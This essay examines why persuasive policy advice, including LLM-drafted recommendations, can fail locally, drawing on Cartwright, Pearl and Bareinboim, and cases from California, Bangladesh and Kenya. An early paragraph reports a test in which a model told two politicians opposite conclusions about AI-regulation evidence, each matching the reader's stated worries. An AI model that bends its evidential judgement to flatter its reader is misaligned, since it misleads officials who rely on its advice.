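# Why persuasive AI policy recommendations may fail in real institutions

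## What has to be true for a policy recommendation to work

A policy recommendation proposes that a specific body take a specific action to produce a specific result, for example that a health ministry tax sugary drinks so that people buy fewer of them. Governments have long received such advice from civil servants, consultants, academics and lobbyists. They now also get it from large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on very large amounts of text that write answers, arguments and plans on request. Within minutes, an LLM can write a recommendation that reads well, cites evidence and persuades decision-makers, but the policy can still fail in the ministry, school system or country that adopts it.

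Every policy recommendation is a causal prediction that a particular action, taken by a particular institution, will produce a certain result. Whether the prediction is correct depends on the institution's staff, its rules and the people it serves, but a reader judges it by what she already knows and how far she trusts a confident style. A reader who knows the institution well will tend to find a wrong prediction unconvincing. She can still be persuaded by one if the facts that determine the outcome are missing from the document and she doesn't know them herself.

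They can also come apart because the advice bends towards the reader. Marsh (2026), in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, describes a small test by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, which asked a model to draft replies to two emails about AI regulation. One came from the office of a centre-left German politician worried about market concentration, the other from the office of a centre-right politician worried about compliance costs. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The first reply came down for strong regulation and the second for caution, each with "medium confidence". Each reply suits its reader, and at most one of them can be right. (Marsh adds that the reversal did not turn up in every such test. The two emails also differed in their stated worries as well as their senders, so the test shows that this can happen and leaves open how often it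 does.)

### Trials, effect sizes and external validity

The strongest evidence that a policy caused something usually comes from a randomised controlled trial (RCT), which assigns a treatment by chance so that researchers can credit a difference in outcome to the treatment. Researchers often report the size of that difference in standard deviations (SD), a unit of spread that makes results on differently marked tests comparable. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 SD moves a pupil from the middle of the range to about the 58th percentile, and 0.4 SD to about the 66th. By an old convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Kraft (2020) objects that the convention is based on a handful of laboratory experiments, mostly with undergraduates, and that well-designed field trials in education often find no effect, so 0.2 SD may be a good result in a real school system.

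External validity is the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in another. Even a well-run trial does not measure it. *Will This Policy Work for You?*, by the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright (2012), separates three claims that policy writing tends to blur: "It works somewhere", "It works in general" and "It will work for us". A randomized controlled trial is good evidence for the first claim, but the overseer (the official, board or legislature that decides whether to act on a recommendation) needs to know whether the third is true.

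### The six conditions

A recommendation gives an overseer sound reason to expect the promised result when six things are true.

1. The sources are real. The cited documents exist, and they contain the findings that the recommendation attributes to them.
2. The effect occurred somewhere. In at least one place the policy itself produced the result, and the result was not the work of something else that happened at the same time.
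3. The mechanism can operate here. A mechanism is the chain of steps by which an action produces its result.
4. The support factors are present here. A support factor is a condition that must be present alongside the policy for it to have its effect, such as enough trained teachers.
5. The implementer can and will carry the policy out as designed. The implementer is the organisation that does the work, often a different one from the organisation that designed or tested the policy.
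6. The effect survives scale. It persists when the programme grows and when people change their behaviour in response to it.

Real sources and a real past effect are reasons to believe the prediction, but a city could get lucky and adopt a good policy based on an invented study. The other four conditions are facts about the place, and they have to hold for the policy to work, whether or not the sources are real.

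Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025), in *Does this policy work here?*, treat a policy as a sequence of causal steps in one setting, and hold that the case for it can be no stronger than the case for its least supported step. Confidence in the whole sequence can be lower than confidence in any single step. An official who is 90 per cent sure of each of the four local conditions, given that the ones before it hold, should be only about 66 per cent sure of all four (0.9⁴). At 80 per cent each, the figure falls to 41 per cent. Cartwright and her co-authors prefer words like "weak" and "strong" to numbers, because officials seldom have good grounds for the numbers. That seems right in practice, but four assumptions that each sound reasonable can still be unlikely to all hold.

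### A city that pays tutors by results

Suppose a city is advised to hold back 40 per cent of what it pays its tutoring firms until their pupils reach an agreed reading score, because a trial in another city found that such contracts raised reading scores by 0.3 standard deviations. The advice comes with a budget, a timetable and a reference to the trial.

The reference may be worthless, either because the trial doesn't exist (LLMs sometimes fabricate citations) or because it measured attendance and someone misreported this as a reading result.

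A recommendation for payment-by-results contracts might also cite a real trial in which reading improved, but not because of the contracts. The existing evidence leaves this possibility open. School districts in more than 20 American states are experimenting with such contracts, and FutureEd's *What Happens When Tutoring and EdTech Vendors' Pay Depends on Student Results?* describes the first independent evaluation, which the research organisation WestEd carried out in eight districts. WestEd compared pupils just below an eligibility cutoff, who received tutoring or educational software, with similar pupils just above it, who did not. Only four of ten interventions allowed that comparison. Three of the four showed gains, and the fourth, an online tutoring programme, had run for only about two months. Because the pupils on both sides of the cutoff were in districts that had signed the contracts,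 the comparison measured the effect of the tutoring and software, not whether paying by results added anything. Each district also got roughly $80,000 worth of coaching from the organisation that promotes the contracts. A recommendation that said "payment by results raised scores in three cases out of four" would therefore claim more than WestEd found.

Next comes the mechanism. The firm stands to lose money, so its managers change something, perhaps by chasing absent pupils or replacing weak tutors; the pupils then get more or better tutoring, and they read better. In the invented city that chain breaks at its second step if the contract already fixes the tutors, the lessons and the timetable, because the managers have nothing left to change. Money on the table does not guarantee the result, at any rate. Chalkbeat's *Denver Public Schools pledged to pay tutoring vendors based on their results*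 recounts how two firms missed some of the targets that would have earned them extra pay. (Missed targets alone cannot settle whether the pupils would have learned less under an ordinary contract.)

Even a sound mechanism depends on local conditions. The city must have enough competent tutors to hire, a reading test given often enough to settle the payments, and someone who can match test scores to tutoring registers. Krausen, Tanner and colleagues (2026) found in WestEd's own report on the eight districts that success depended heavily on district capacity and on whether schools wanted the scheme.

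The schools then have to follow the design. In the American districts, some schools filled empty tutoring seats with higher-achieving pupils who were not supposed to have them, and some could not get eligible pupils to attend after-school sessions. One district opened its reading software to every first grader who had less than a perfect score on a kindergarten test. These decisions are understandable, since an empty seat looks like waste to a head teacher, but they turn a programme for struggling readers partly into a programme for other children.

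Finally, a tutoring programme that works in ten of the city's schools may lose much of its effect in two hundred. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, pooled more than 260 randomised trials. In the trials that most resembled large American programmes judged by standardised tests, the average effect was a third to a half as large as in the whole collection. In a talk on the same work, Schueler, Kraft and Falken (2024) said that policymakers had expected an effect of 0.4 SD, but that 0.15 to 0.2 SD was realistic. Kraft told Education Week (2025) that this is partly because larger programmes tend to give each tutor more pupils and each pupil less time.

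Firms paid by results may also pick the pupils who are easiest to help, or game the measure. *How Outcomes-Based Contracting Reshapes School District-Vendor Relationships* describes American contracting standards meant to limit this danger, which tie roughly 40 per cent of a contract's value to outcomes and guarantee base funding for the rest.

The advice to the invented city would be the same if any one of these things went wrong. It would include the same budget, timetable and 0.3 SD figure whether or not the city had tutors to hire, and whether its schools kept the seats for struggling readers or filled them with whoever turned up. A careful reader could catch the missing trial by searching for it and the misread trial by reading it, but checking the rest takes calls to firms and visits to schools. A better recommendation would list the support factors it assumes, so that the overseer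 knew what to check, but the list would not show whether the city had them.

### What officials use language models for

Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) divide policymaking into collecting information, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*. They think LLMs can help with all four and are perhaps most capable at drafting. Reported uses fit that division. UNSW's *The future of Generative AI in policy work* (2025) reports that Australian policymakers use the models to summarise and retrieve information. In Britain, *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, from the think tank Institute for Government, describes tools that summarise submissions to ministers and group the responses to public consultations. It also describes officials who in effect ask a model for policy recommendations,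 either by having it synthesise the evidence on a problem and suggest an intervention or by having it draw up a long list of options for them to cut down.

AI use in policymaking is growing, though nobody has a full count. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports a survey of 2,060 American federal policymakers and senior staff in which 27 per cent said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 per cent a year earlier. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports, based on a freedom of information request, that the British Ministry of Defence keeps no central record of this use.

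### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

An LLM builds its answer one fragment of text at a time, choosing each according to probabilities learned from its training text. Fourie and colleagues conclude that the output is plausible but not necessarily correct, and that it largely lacks whatever was missing from the training text.

This suggests that AI advice might fail in particular places because much of what decides whether a policy works in a given hospital or school may never have been written down. In the Institute for Government's example of a plan to make hospitals more efficient, a model can summarise the published research on health policy, but the plan's author also needs to know which parts of the system people are currently gaming and how doctors, nurses and administrators will respond to a change. If this hypothesis is right, AI advice should do fairly well on sources and past effects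 and worse on support factors, implementers and people's reactions.

This is only a hypothesis, and the early evidence is mixed. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models 15 Romanian legislative changes and asked for the reasons behind each. Another model then scored each answer out of five for how closely it matched the official explanation. Laws that followed a familiar template, such as those implementing EU directives, averaged 4.53. A proposal to earmark money for one religious institution averaged 3.93, and for laws of that sort the models tended to give plausible reasons with no basis in fact. The gap is in the predicted direction, but it is modest, the sample is tiny, and the models were small or older. *Street-Level AI* (2025) tested off-the-shelf models on the harder local judgement of which homeless people should get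 help first. The models' rankings bore almost no relation to the local scoring system, and in some cases ran against it.

However, *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) found that models can infer experts' unspoken knowledge from records of their decisions and put it into words that help novices. Officials can also give a model their own files. So the gap in a model's knowledge, if there is one, may include only unwritten knowledge that has left no trace in any record it can access.

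Human advisers have the same problem. A consultant who visits for two weeks also works largely from documents, and "best practice" means something that worked elsewhere. The proper comparison for an LLM's recommendation is the advice the overseer would otherwise have had, which has to meet the same six conditions.

Policy recommendations have often failed to meet the conditions they need to work. Cartwright describes how the World Bank funded a nutrition project in Bangladesh modelled on an acclaimed one in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which combined feeding and health measures with teaching for pregnant women. Evaluators credited the Indian project and other nutrition programmes with half to three-quarters of the fall in malnutrition where it ran. In Bangladesh, one assessment found that after six years malnutrition was as common in the project areas as outside them. Carers in the project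 areas had learned more about feeding children, so the failure came at some step between learning and better nutrition.

Mexico's Progresa programme, which paid mothers if they used health services and sent their children to school, inspired cash transfers in some thirty countries. Its founder, Santiago Levy, has said that such schemes will obviously fail in many of the places that ask for them. Some of these places lack the clinics that people would have to attend for the scheme to work.

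## Theory: when a causal claim holds in a new place

The officials who took Tamil Nadu's nutrition project to Bangladesh had a favourable evaluation of a real programme. Two groups of theorists have tried to state what else such officials need to know. Nancy Cartwright and her co-authors use argument and example, while the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim use diagrams and probabilities. Pearl and Bareinboim study whether, and by what formula, someone can compute a causal effect for one population from measurements made in another, a question they call transportability. In simple cases the two approaches give the same number, but the two groups disagree about how often anyone is in a position to calculate it.

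### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

Cartwright, in *Evidence*, a collection of her papers, reprints the theory chapter of *Evidence-Based Policy*, a 2012 book that she wrote with Jeremy Hardie. Cartwright and Hardie hold that a fact is evidence for a prediction only if it serves as a premise in a good argument for that prediction. So a successful trial somewhere else is not yet evidence about this place. Someone has to supply the remaining premises. Their argument runs:

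1. In the original place, the policy produced the result.
2. It is able to fill the same causal role in the new place, which means that it can help to bring about the result in the same way.
3. At least some people in the new place have the support factors that it depends on.

Therefore the policy will work here. In this argument, "work" means only that the policy helps at least some people. It could still harm others, or even make the average outcome worse. Even this conclusion needs all three premises, and a trial supports only the first.

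Support factors matter because causes seldom act alone. The philosopher J. L. Mackie called a typical cause an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. A small class is insufficient to raise a child's reading score, since the child also needs a competent teacher and a room to learn in. The whole combination is unnecessary, since children can improve in other ways. Within that combination, though, the small class may be necessary for the score to rise.

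Cartwright puts this into a simple equation for the outcome of one person, say one pupil:

Y = α + βX + W

Y is the pupil's reading score. X is 1 if she gets the policy, here a small class, and 0 if she doesn't. α is her starting level, W is the contribution of every other cause that acts separately from the policy, and β is what the policy adds for her. Cartwright argues that β varies between pupils because it stands for all the support factors at once. It may be large for a pupil with a good teacher and zero for a pupil whose class meets in a corridor. In an ideal trial, random assignment makes α and W the same on average in both groups, so the difference between the groups' average scores is the average of β.

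The average effect can therefore be zero even if half the pupils gain a lot and the rest lose just as much. Except by coincidence, the average will be the same in a second place only if the same combinations of support factors occur there in the same proportions.

Cartwright and Hardie object to the usual advice to apply a trial's result wherever the population is "sufficiently similar". They think the advice is vague and that similarity is the wrong goal. Their example is a paper on Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that helped families leave public housing. The paper limited its findings to people in high-rise public housing in the mid-1990s who wanted to move and were organised enough to apply. Cartwright and Hardie complain that this list is a jumble, with no explanation of why those features matter and others don't. A city adopting a policy also has no reason to copy the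 trial's mix of support factors, since it should want a better one.

### Class sizes in Tennessee and California

Cartwright and Hardie call the search for support factors horizontal search. A planner needs some idea of how the policy produced its effect in the original place before she can list what had to be there for it to do so. *Evidence alone is not enough* (Hardie and Cartwright, 2012) gives the example of security cameras in car parks. Cameras that work by frightening thieves off should be visible, while cameras that work by letting the police catch thieves in the act should be hidden, with enough police nearby to make an arrest.

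Their main example is class size. From 1985 to 1989, Tennessee ran Project STAR, a trial that randomly assigned about 11,600 pupils in kindergarten through third grade to classes of 13 to 17 or 22 to 25. Some of the larger classes also had a teaching assistant. Alan Krueger (1999), in *Experimental Estimates of Education Production Functions*, found that pupils scored about four percentile points higher, or around 0.2 standard deviations, after their first year in a small class.

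In 1996 California offered its school districts $650 a year for every pupil they taught in a class of 20 or fewer, in the same early grades. Classes there had averaged about 29. Nearly every district took the money, so they all needed more teachers at once. Bohrnstedt and Stecher (2002) found in *What We Have Learned About Class Size Reduction in California*, the final report of the official evaluation, that the number of teachers in these grades grew by more than a third within two years. In that time, the share without full credentials rose from about 2 per cent to more than 12 per cent. Schools in poor areas had the most trouble finding qualified teachers. Schools also turned libraries, music rooms and special-education rooms into classrooms.

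Tennessee's trial needed only a few extra teachers in each of about 80 schools, and schools joined voluntarily, so those without a spare room could stay out. California could not have foreseen a statewide shortage from the trial's results, but it could have done so by calculating that cutting classes from 29 to 20 takes 45 per cent more teachers for the same number of pupils.

Hardie and Cartwright's claim that the policy failed in California is stronger than the evidence supports. Bohrnstedt and Stecher called the effect on achievement inconclusive, partly because so many schools reduced class sizes at once that few remained for comparison. Jepsen and Rivkin (2009), in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, avoided this problem by using year-to-year changes in class size. They found that smaller classes raised reading and mathematics scores, but that inexperienced, uncertified teachers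 offset part of the gain, particularly in schools with many poor and minority pupils. California's treatment also differed from Tennessee's, since a class of 20 is closer to Tennessee's regular classes than to its small ones. The case is therefore good evidence that a missing support factor can shrink an effect, but weaker evidence that one eliminated it.

### Mothers and mothers-in-law in Bangladesh

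Planners can also go wrong in how they describe the cause. The Tamil Nadu project taught mothers, but it is equally true that it taught whoever ran the household. Hardie and Cartwright say this was the mother in Tamil Nadu and the mother-in-law in Bangladesh, so a project that copied "teach the mother" did not copy what had worked. They call the search for the right description vertical search, because the planner has to move up to a more general description of the policy before moving back down to the specifics of a new place.

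Cartwright arrives at a more general principle in steps. The planners may have assumed that children's nutrition improves if mothers know more and the project supplies extra food. That was untrue in Bangladesh, where some families gave the child the project's food and passed the child's usual meal to someone else. Nutrition might still improve if mothers know more and the child actually eats more. But in rural Bangladesh men do the shopping, and in many households the mother-in-law decides who eats what. Cartwright's final principle is therefore about the people who provide the child with supplemental food, control what food the family gets and how it is shared out, and put the child's interests first in doing so. That principle could well hold in both places, but nobody can apply it without finding out who those people are.

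Climbing to a more general description carries its own risk, because the same action can fit more than one. Cartwright's example is British social workers who press fathers to attend parenting classes. This may count as informing a carer, which should help the child. In some communities it may also count as a public humiliation, which could make the father violent. A study of the classes elsewhere would not show which description matters more in a given community.

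The philosophers' account of the Bangladesh project is simpler than the evaluations. The mother-in-law explanation comes from White (2009), *Theory-Based Impact Evaluation*, which treats it as one weak link among several. The project trained village women to weigh infants, plot their weight on growth charts and enrol those who were growing badly for feeding and advice. About 90 per cent of eligible women brought their children. Only "a sizeable minority" of women lived with a mother-in-law, though in more conservative areas those women were less likely to take part. One focus group said they would follow the advice once their mothers-in-law had died. Some of the advice was also unlikely to do much even if women followed it. The project aimed to raise birth weights by getting women to gain more weight in pregnancy, but a mother's weight before pregnancy matters more.

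The World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005), which White also prepared, puts numbers on the other weak links:

- About 70 per cent of the children who qualified for food were not getting it.
- The evaluators showed sample growth charts to ten of the village workers, and none of them could pick out the child who was growing adequately.
- Of the women who received food, 32 per cent said they had shared it.
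- In the project areas, 94 per cent of women knew they should avoid hard work during pregnancy, and 53 per cent avoided it.

The report attributes the poor result mainly to bad implementation, especially in the training of the village workers, and to mothers' lack of resources. It treats mothers-in-law as a smaller factor. *Assessing interventions to improve child nutrition* (White and Masset, 2007) also attributes the gap between what women knew and what they did to a shortage of resources, including time.

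Each diagnosis identifies a different flaw in the argument. If the project taught the wrong person, it could not play the causal role it had played in Tamil Nadu. If mothers lacked food and time, a support factor was missing. If the workers could not read a growth chart, Bangladesh never really ran the Tamil Nadu programme, and the result is weak evidence about whether mothers were the right people to teach. The World Bank leans towards this last reading. The project paid little attention to other family members, so its data cannot show how much teaching mothers-in-law would have added.

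There is also a dispute about whether the project failed. Its targets were to cut severe malnutrition by 40 per cent and moderate malnutrition by 25 per cent. The finding of no difference came from a survey by the charity Save the Children, which put severe malnutrition at 11 per cent in project areas and 12 per cent elsewhere, and moderate malnutrition at 35 and 36 per cent. Levinson and Rohde (2005), responding in the journal *Health Policy and Planning* to an article that used this survey, called the data flawed because the comparison areas lay next to the project areas, so some of the benefit could have spilled over, and because nobody had measured either group at the start. Both objections are fair, but the World Bank's own re-analysis also found little difference. It built its comparison group from a national nutrition survey, which makes spillover less of a worry, and by the end the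 differences were only 1.2 percentage points in moderate malnutrition and 0.2 in severe malnutrition. The project seems to have had little effect on average, although feeding did help the most malnourished children.

Even the premise of success in Tamil Nadu is less secure than it looks. Cartwright calls that success uncontroversial, but White says no study of it was rigorous by today's standards.

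The proposal's history helps show how persuasive advice goes wrong. A 1985 World Bank study concluded that malnutrition in Bangladesh was essentially a problem of poverty and rural employment. The project's appraisal document argued instead that feeding habits mattered at least as much. It mentioned mothers 35 times, husbands once and mothers-in-law once. The finance ministry objected to the plan, and British aid officials wanted a better understanding of the causes of malnutrition before anyone designed a large project. World Bank staff responded with a question-and-answer document, a video, visits to Tamil Nadu and Indonesia, and a computer program that projected the benefits of better nutrition. They also cut the project from 70 sub-districts to 40, and the ministry then withdrew its objections.

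Early monitoring then showed large falls in malnutrition, and the Bank began preparing a national version before any thorough evaluation. White reports that malnutrition was falling across the country because rice yields and incomes were rising and rice was getting cheaper. The national programme kept the same model, failed, and closed early after three years.

### Selection diagrams and the transport formula

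In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain that writing on this subject mostly lists threats, the ways a result might fail to carry over to a new place, and seldom states the assumptions under which it would carry over. They start with a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second. They turn this into a selection diagram by adding a selection node S, with an arrow into every variable whose causes may work differently, or whose background conditions may differ, between the two places. The important assumptions are the missing arrows, since leaving out the arrow from a selection node to a variable asserts that the two places produce that variable in the same way.

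Take an invented trial of scripted reading lessons. X is whether a school uses the lessons, Y is its pupils' reading score, and Z is whether a supervisor regularly visits the school to check that teachers follow the script. Suppose the trial city and the adopting city differ only in how many schools have supervisors. The selection diagram is

S → Z → Y ← X

and the effect in the adopting city follows from the transport formula:

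P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The symbols mean the following.

- P is a probability in the trial city, and P* is a probability in the adopting city.
- The small letters x, y and z are particular values of X, Y and Z.
- The vertical bar means "given".
- do(x) means that someone sets X to the value x, as the researchers in a trial do. Merely finding schools that already have that value is different, because schools that chose the lessons for themselves may be unusual in other ways.
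- Σ_z means: work out what follows for each value of z, here supervised and unsupervised, and add the results.

The formula weights the trial's result for each kind of school by how common that kind is in the adopting city.

The derivation is short. It is always legitimate to split the adopting city's schools by supervision:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x))

In this example, the lessons do not change which schools have supervisors, so P*(z | do(x)) equals P*(z), the share of schools with supervisors, which a city official could count today. No selection node points at Y, so schools with the same supervision respond alike in both cities. The trial's measurement of P(y | do(x), z) can therefore replace the unmeasured P*(y | do(x), z).

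The formula gives the full distribution of scores, but the same weighting works for average effects. Suppose the lessons raise scores by 0.30 SD in supervised schools and do nothing in the others. In the trial city 80 per cent of schools had supervisors, so the average effect was

0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.24 SD.

In the adopting city 20 per cent have them:

0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0 = 0.06 SD.

The 0.24 SD cited in a recommendation is correct for the trial but four times too high for the adopting city. Cartwright's equation gives the same answer. In it, β is 0.30 in a supervised school and zero in an unsupervised one, so it averages 0.24 in the trial city and 0.06 in the adopting city.

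### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The calculation requires the effect of the lessons in schools with and without supervisors, and the share of the adopting city's schools that have supervisors. Either can be missing. If the trial did not record which schools had supervisors, its report contains only the average effect of 0.24. That average is consistent with the lessons adding 0.24 in every school, in which case the adopting city should expect 0.24, and also with the example, in which the city should expect 0.06. If the trial did record supervision but the adopting city does not know how many of its own schools have supervisors, the expected effect could be anything from zero to 0.30. A trial run entirely in supervised schools would provide no information about the 80 per cent of the adopting city's schools that lack supervisors.

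Reweighting can also mislead when all the numbers are available. Suppose that supervisors visit 80 per cent of schools in both cities, but the adopting city records a visit only when the supervisor files a written report, which happens in 20 per cent of schools. The cities differ only in their paperwork, so the right prediction is the original 0.24. An analyst who reweights by the recorded figure will get 0.06 and may advise against a good programme. Pearl and Bareinboim make this point with an example in which language skills stand in for age. If two cities have the same mix of ages and differ only in language skills, the trial result carries over unchanged.

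Or suppose that the programme itself pays for supervisors. Adopting it will then change the share of schools that have one, so the right weight is P*(z | do(x)), the share that will have supervisors once the programme is running, rather than today's share. If that is 70 per cent, and supervision on its own has no effect on reading, the effect is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 SD. The city can't count this share in advance, so it has to forecast it or run a pilot.

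So one trial and one local figure of 20 per cent can support a prediction of 0.06, 0.24 or 0.21, depending on the causal story we assume, and we cannot tell from the data alone which story is right.

The worst case is a difference in the mechanism itself. Perhaps supervisors in the trial city coached teachers, while those in the adopting city only check the attendance register, and the lessons add just 0.10 SD in the schools they visit. The true effect is then 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 SD, but the formula still gives 0.06. On a correct diagram, a selection node would point directly at Y, and the formula would no longer apply. A change in who runs a programme can make this kind of difference. In Kenya, extra teachers on short contracts raised test scores when a charity ran the scheme but not when the government did.

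Pearl and Bareinboim also devised a procedure that takes a selection diagram and either produces a valid formula or shows that none exists without further assumptions or new experiments. This is more useful than a list of worries because an official can learn that reanalysing the old trial cannot answer her question and that she needs a local test.

However, the formula predicts only what will happen with the supervision a city already has. An official who sees a prediction of 0.06 may want to hire more supervisors, but the formula doesn't show whether that would work. Supervised schools may respond better because of the supervisor, or because cities send supervisors to schools whose head teachers are already well organised. In the second case, new supervisors in badly organised schools would achieve little. In Cartwright's terms, supervision is a "support factor" only if it helps to cause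 the effect, so a planner who uses her vocabulary has to ask at the start whether it does.

### What a trial can show

Deaton and Cartwright (2018) argue in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* that people expect too much of trials. People expect random assignment to make the two groups alike in everything except the treatment, and they expect the result to be useful elsewhere without much further thought.

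Random assignment makes the groups alike on average over many hypothetical repetitions, but not necessarily in any single trial. Suppose ten schools enter a trial, two of them have outstanding head teachers, and a lottery puts five schools in each group. The chance that both outstanding heads land in the same group is four in nine. Larger trials make such imbalances less likely, and researchers can also pair similar schools before drawing lots. Standard statistical tests are meant to allow for the imbalances that remain. Deaton and Cartwright reply that the tests can mislead when a few individuals have very large effects, and that pairing schools well takes prior knowledge of what matters, which many people hoped a trial would make unnecessary.

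Deaton and Cartwright say that a trial's estimate applies to the people who were in it, and that anyone who extends it to others must justify doing so. They want researchers to keep using trials but combine them with theory and other methods to find out why things work. In an earlier lecture that Cartwright quotes, Deaton said that thirty years of project evaluation in sociology, education and criminology were largely unsuccessful because evaluators had asked whether projects worked instead of why.

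Advocates of trials have several answers. *Better LATE Than Nothing* (Imbens 2010) argues that a credible estimate for some population is worth having even when it is not the population one cares about most. *The Experimental Approach to Development Economics* (Banerjee and Duflo 2009) points out that studies without random assignment are also about particular places, so their results may not carry over either, and it is less certain that they show cause and effect. Researchers can repeat a trial in other settings to see how much the effect varies. Cartwright quotes Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, who think that people and places are similar enough that a well-understood past is informative about the future.

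Imbens, Banerjee and Duflo seem right that, among studies done in the wrong place, a strong one is better than a weak one, and nothing in Deaton and Cartwright's argument shows otherwise. But this only supports trials over other kinds of study. An official with one good trial from another country still lacks the premises about her own country that she needs to apply the result there. Angrist and Pischke suppose that places differ little. Whether they are right is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by subject, so evidence from medicine can't settle it for school systems.

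The two sides have also moved closer. *The Generalizability Puzzle* (Bates and Glennerster, 2017) came from J-PAL, the research network at MIT that did most to spread trials in development economics, but much of its advice is close to Cartwright's. It advises officials to break a programme into the steps by which it is supposed to work, and to check local conditions and capacity for each. Martin Williams's mechanism mapping turns a similar check into a working procedure.

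### Whether anyone has the missing knowledge

Cartwright's deeper worry is that the causal principles behind social policy are local and fragile. She illustrates how little one can infer from outward similarity with three toasters that do the same job but, she presumes, have different insides. Schools and households may differ at least as much. She also cites the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a policy can destroy the regularity it relies on, because people change their behaviour once a government starts to manipulate the cause. In the nutrition case, women who meet at the classes might hear about jobs, go out to work and leave the feeding to the eldest child. Teaching mothers would then no longer improve how the children are fed.

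Cartwright and Stegenga (2011), in *A Theory of Evidence for Evidence-Based Policy*, compare predicting a policy's effect to predicting whether a newly designed laser will produce a coherent beam before it is first switched on. That is hard even for engineers, who have better theories and more controlled conditions than a ministry. Cartwright and Stegenga conclude that officials should expect a lot of uncertainty and avoid big changes that are hard to reverse.

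Deaton and Cartwright apply this doubt to transportability. They accept Pearl and Bareinboim's theorems but object that the theorems assume we already know which causal facts the two places share. The main advantage of a trial was that researchers could run one without knowing the causal structure, and they lose that advantage when they try to use the result in another place.

In his reply, *Challenging the hegemony of randomized controlled trials*, Pearl (2018) agrees that trials deserve no automatic priority, and he thinks that the formal methods meet the demand for a principled way to apply their results elsewhere. On his view, anyone who applies a result from another place already relies on assumptions about what the two places share. A diagram makes those assumptions explicit, so people who know the place can dispute them one arrow at a time, and the mathematics then determines what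 follows from them.

Both can be right, because someone can need an assumption without having grounds for it. Pearl's reply is strong against officials who think they can avoid causal assumptions by sticking to the data. It helps less when an official has drawn the diagram but can't tell whether a selection node belongs on Y. The formal method also begins after someone has chosen the variables. A planner who chose "mother's knowledge" as a variable could draw a neat diagram of the Bangladesh project and never think of the mother-in-law. The vertical search that would have led her to "the knowledge of whoever controls the food" has to come before the diagram, and no algorithm in this literature performs it.

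How often the knowledge is available probably depends on the kind of fact. California could have estimated its need for teachers from class sizes and enrolment. In Bangladesh, White says that the evaluators identified the mother-in-law effect by reading anthropology. The project's fieldworkers and the women they served also told the World Bank's evaluators that the teaching should have included other family members. A planner who had asked the fieldworkers and the women beforehand would have known where a selection node belonged, but could not have calculated how far to lower the expected effect, because nobody had measured what the teaching achieved in households run by a mother-in-law.

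## Trials of policies moved to new implementers or larger scale

After the nutrition project in Bangladesh and the class-size policy in California, people were left arguing about what had gone wrong. A few research teams have avoided some of that argument by running a trial of the move itself. They took a policy that had already succeeded and tested it again with a different organisation in charge, or with many times more people. The effects usually shrank, which can happen for at least four reasons:

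- A different organisation runs the programme, and does so less well or under different pressures.
- The programme reaches different people, or the same people in different circumstances.
- The programme grows large enough to change its surroundings. It may push down wages, push up prices, use up the supply of good staff or provoke organised opposition.
- The first result was too high, either through luck or because researchers and journals tend to publish successes.

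When a programme has a smaller effect under a new organisation, better management might help if the organisation runs it badly, but not if the first trial overestimated the effect.

### Contract teachers in Kenya

A contract teacher works for a fixed term, usually for much less than a civil servant earns, and the school can decline to renew the contract. In principle, hiring contract teachers helps pupils because classes are smaller, the school can keep only the good teachers, and teachers without tenure have a reason to work hard.

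When Kenya considered hiring contract teachers nationwide, the idea had unusually good evidence behind it. *Scaling Up What Works* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2013) lists three successful trials. In Indian cities, a charity hired young women to tutor pupils who had fallen behind, and scores rose by 0.28 SD. In Andhra Pradesh, also in India, an extra contract teacher raised scores by 0.15 SD in mathematics and 0.13 SD in language. In western Kenya, pupils in a charity-run scheme scored 0.21 SD higher with a contract teacher than with a civil servant. A recommendation to hire contract teachers across Kenya could therefore have cited trials from two countries, including Kenya.

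The government announced such a programme in 2009, and the same researchers designed a trial around its pilot. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. The trial covered 192 state primary schools in all eight provinces. A lottery decided which 64 schools got no extra teacher, which 64 got one through the Ministry of Education, and which 64 got one through World Vision Kenya, the local branch of an international charity. Both programmes used the same contracts and timetable and lasted 17 months from June 2010, so the trial isolated the effect of who was in charge.

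The table shows the effect on combined English and mathematics scores, in standard deviations, for three ways of doing the comparison.

| Comparison with schools that got no teacher | World Vision | Government | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final scores only | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Final scores, adjusted for each school's earlier scores | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Change within each school | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.20 |

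Bold and colleagues prefer the adjusted figures, which are also the ones people usually cite. In these, the charity's teachers raised scores by about 0.18 SD and the government's had no effect. But the table also shows how much this contrast depends on the adjustment. By chance, pupils in the government's schools started about 0.1 SD ahead of those in the World Vision schools overall, and 0.18 SD ahead in second grade. Schools that start ahead and finish level have gained less, so adjusting makes sense. The researchers ran the lottery by drawing coloured balls from bags after the first round of tests, and they found no sign of tampering when they checked. Still, this is the kind of chance imbalance that Deaton and Cartwright warn about, and even after the adjustment the gap is only borderline statistically significant in one of the two versions. The trial is good evidence that the implementer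 mattered, but it is less conclusive than its reputation suggests.

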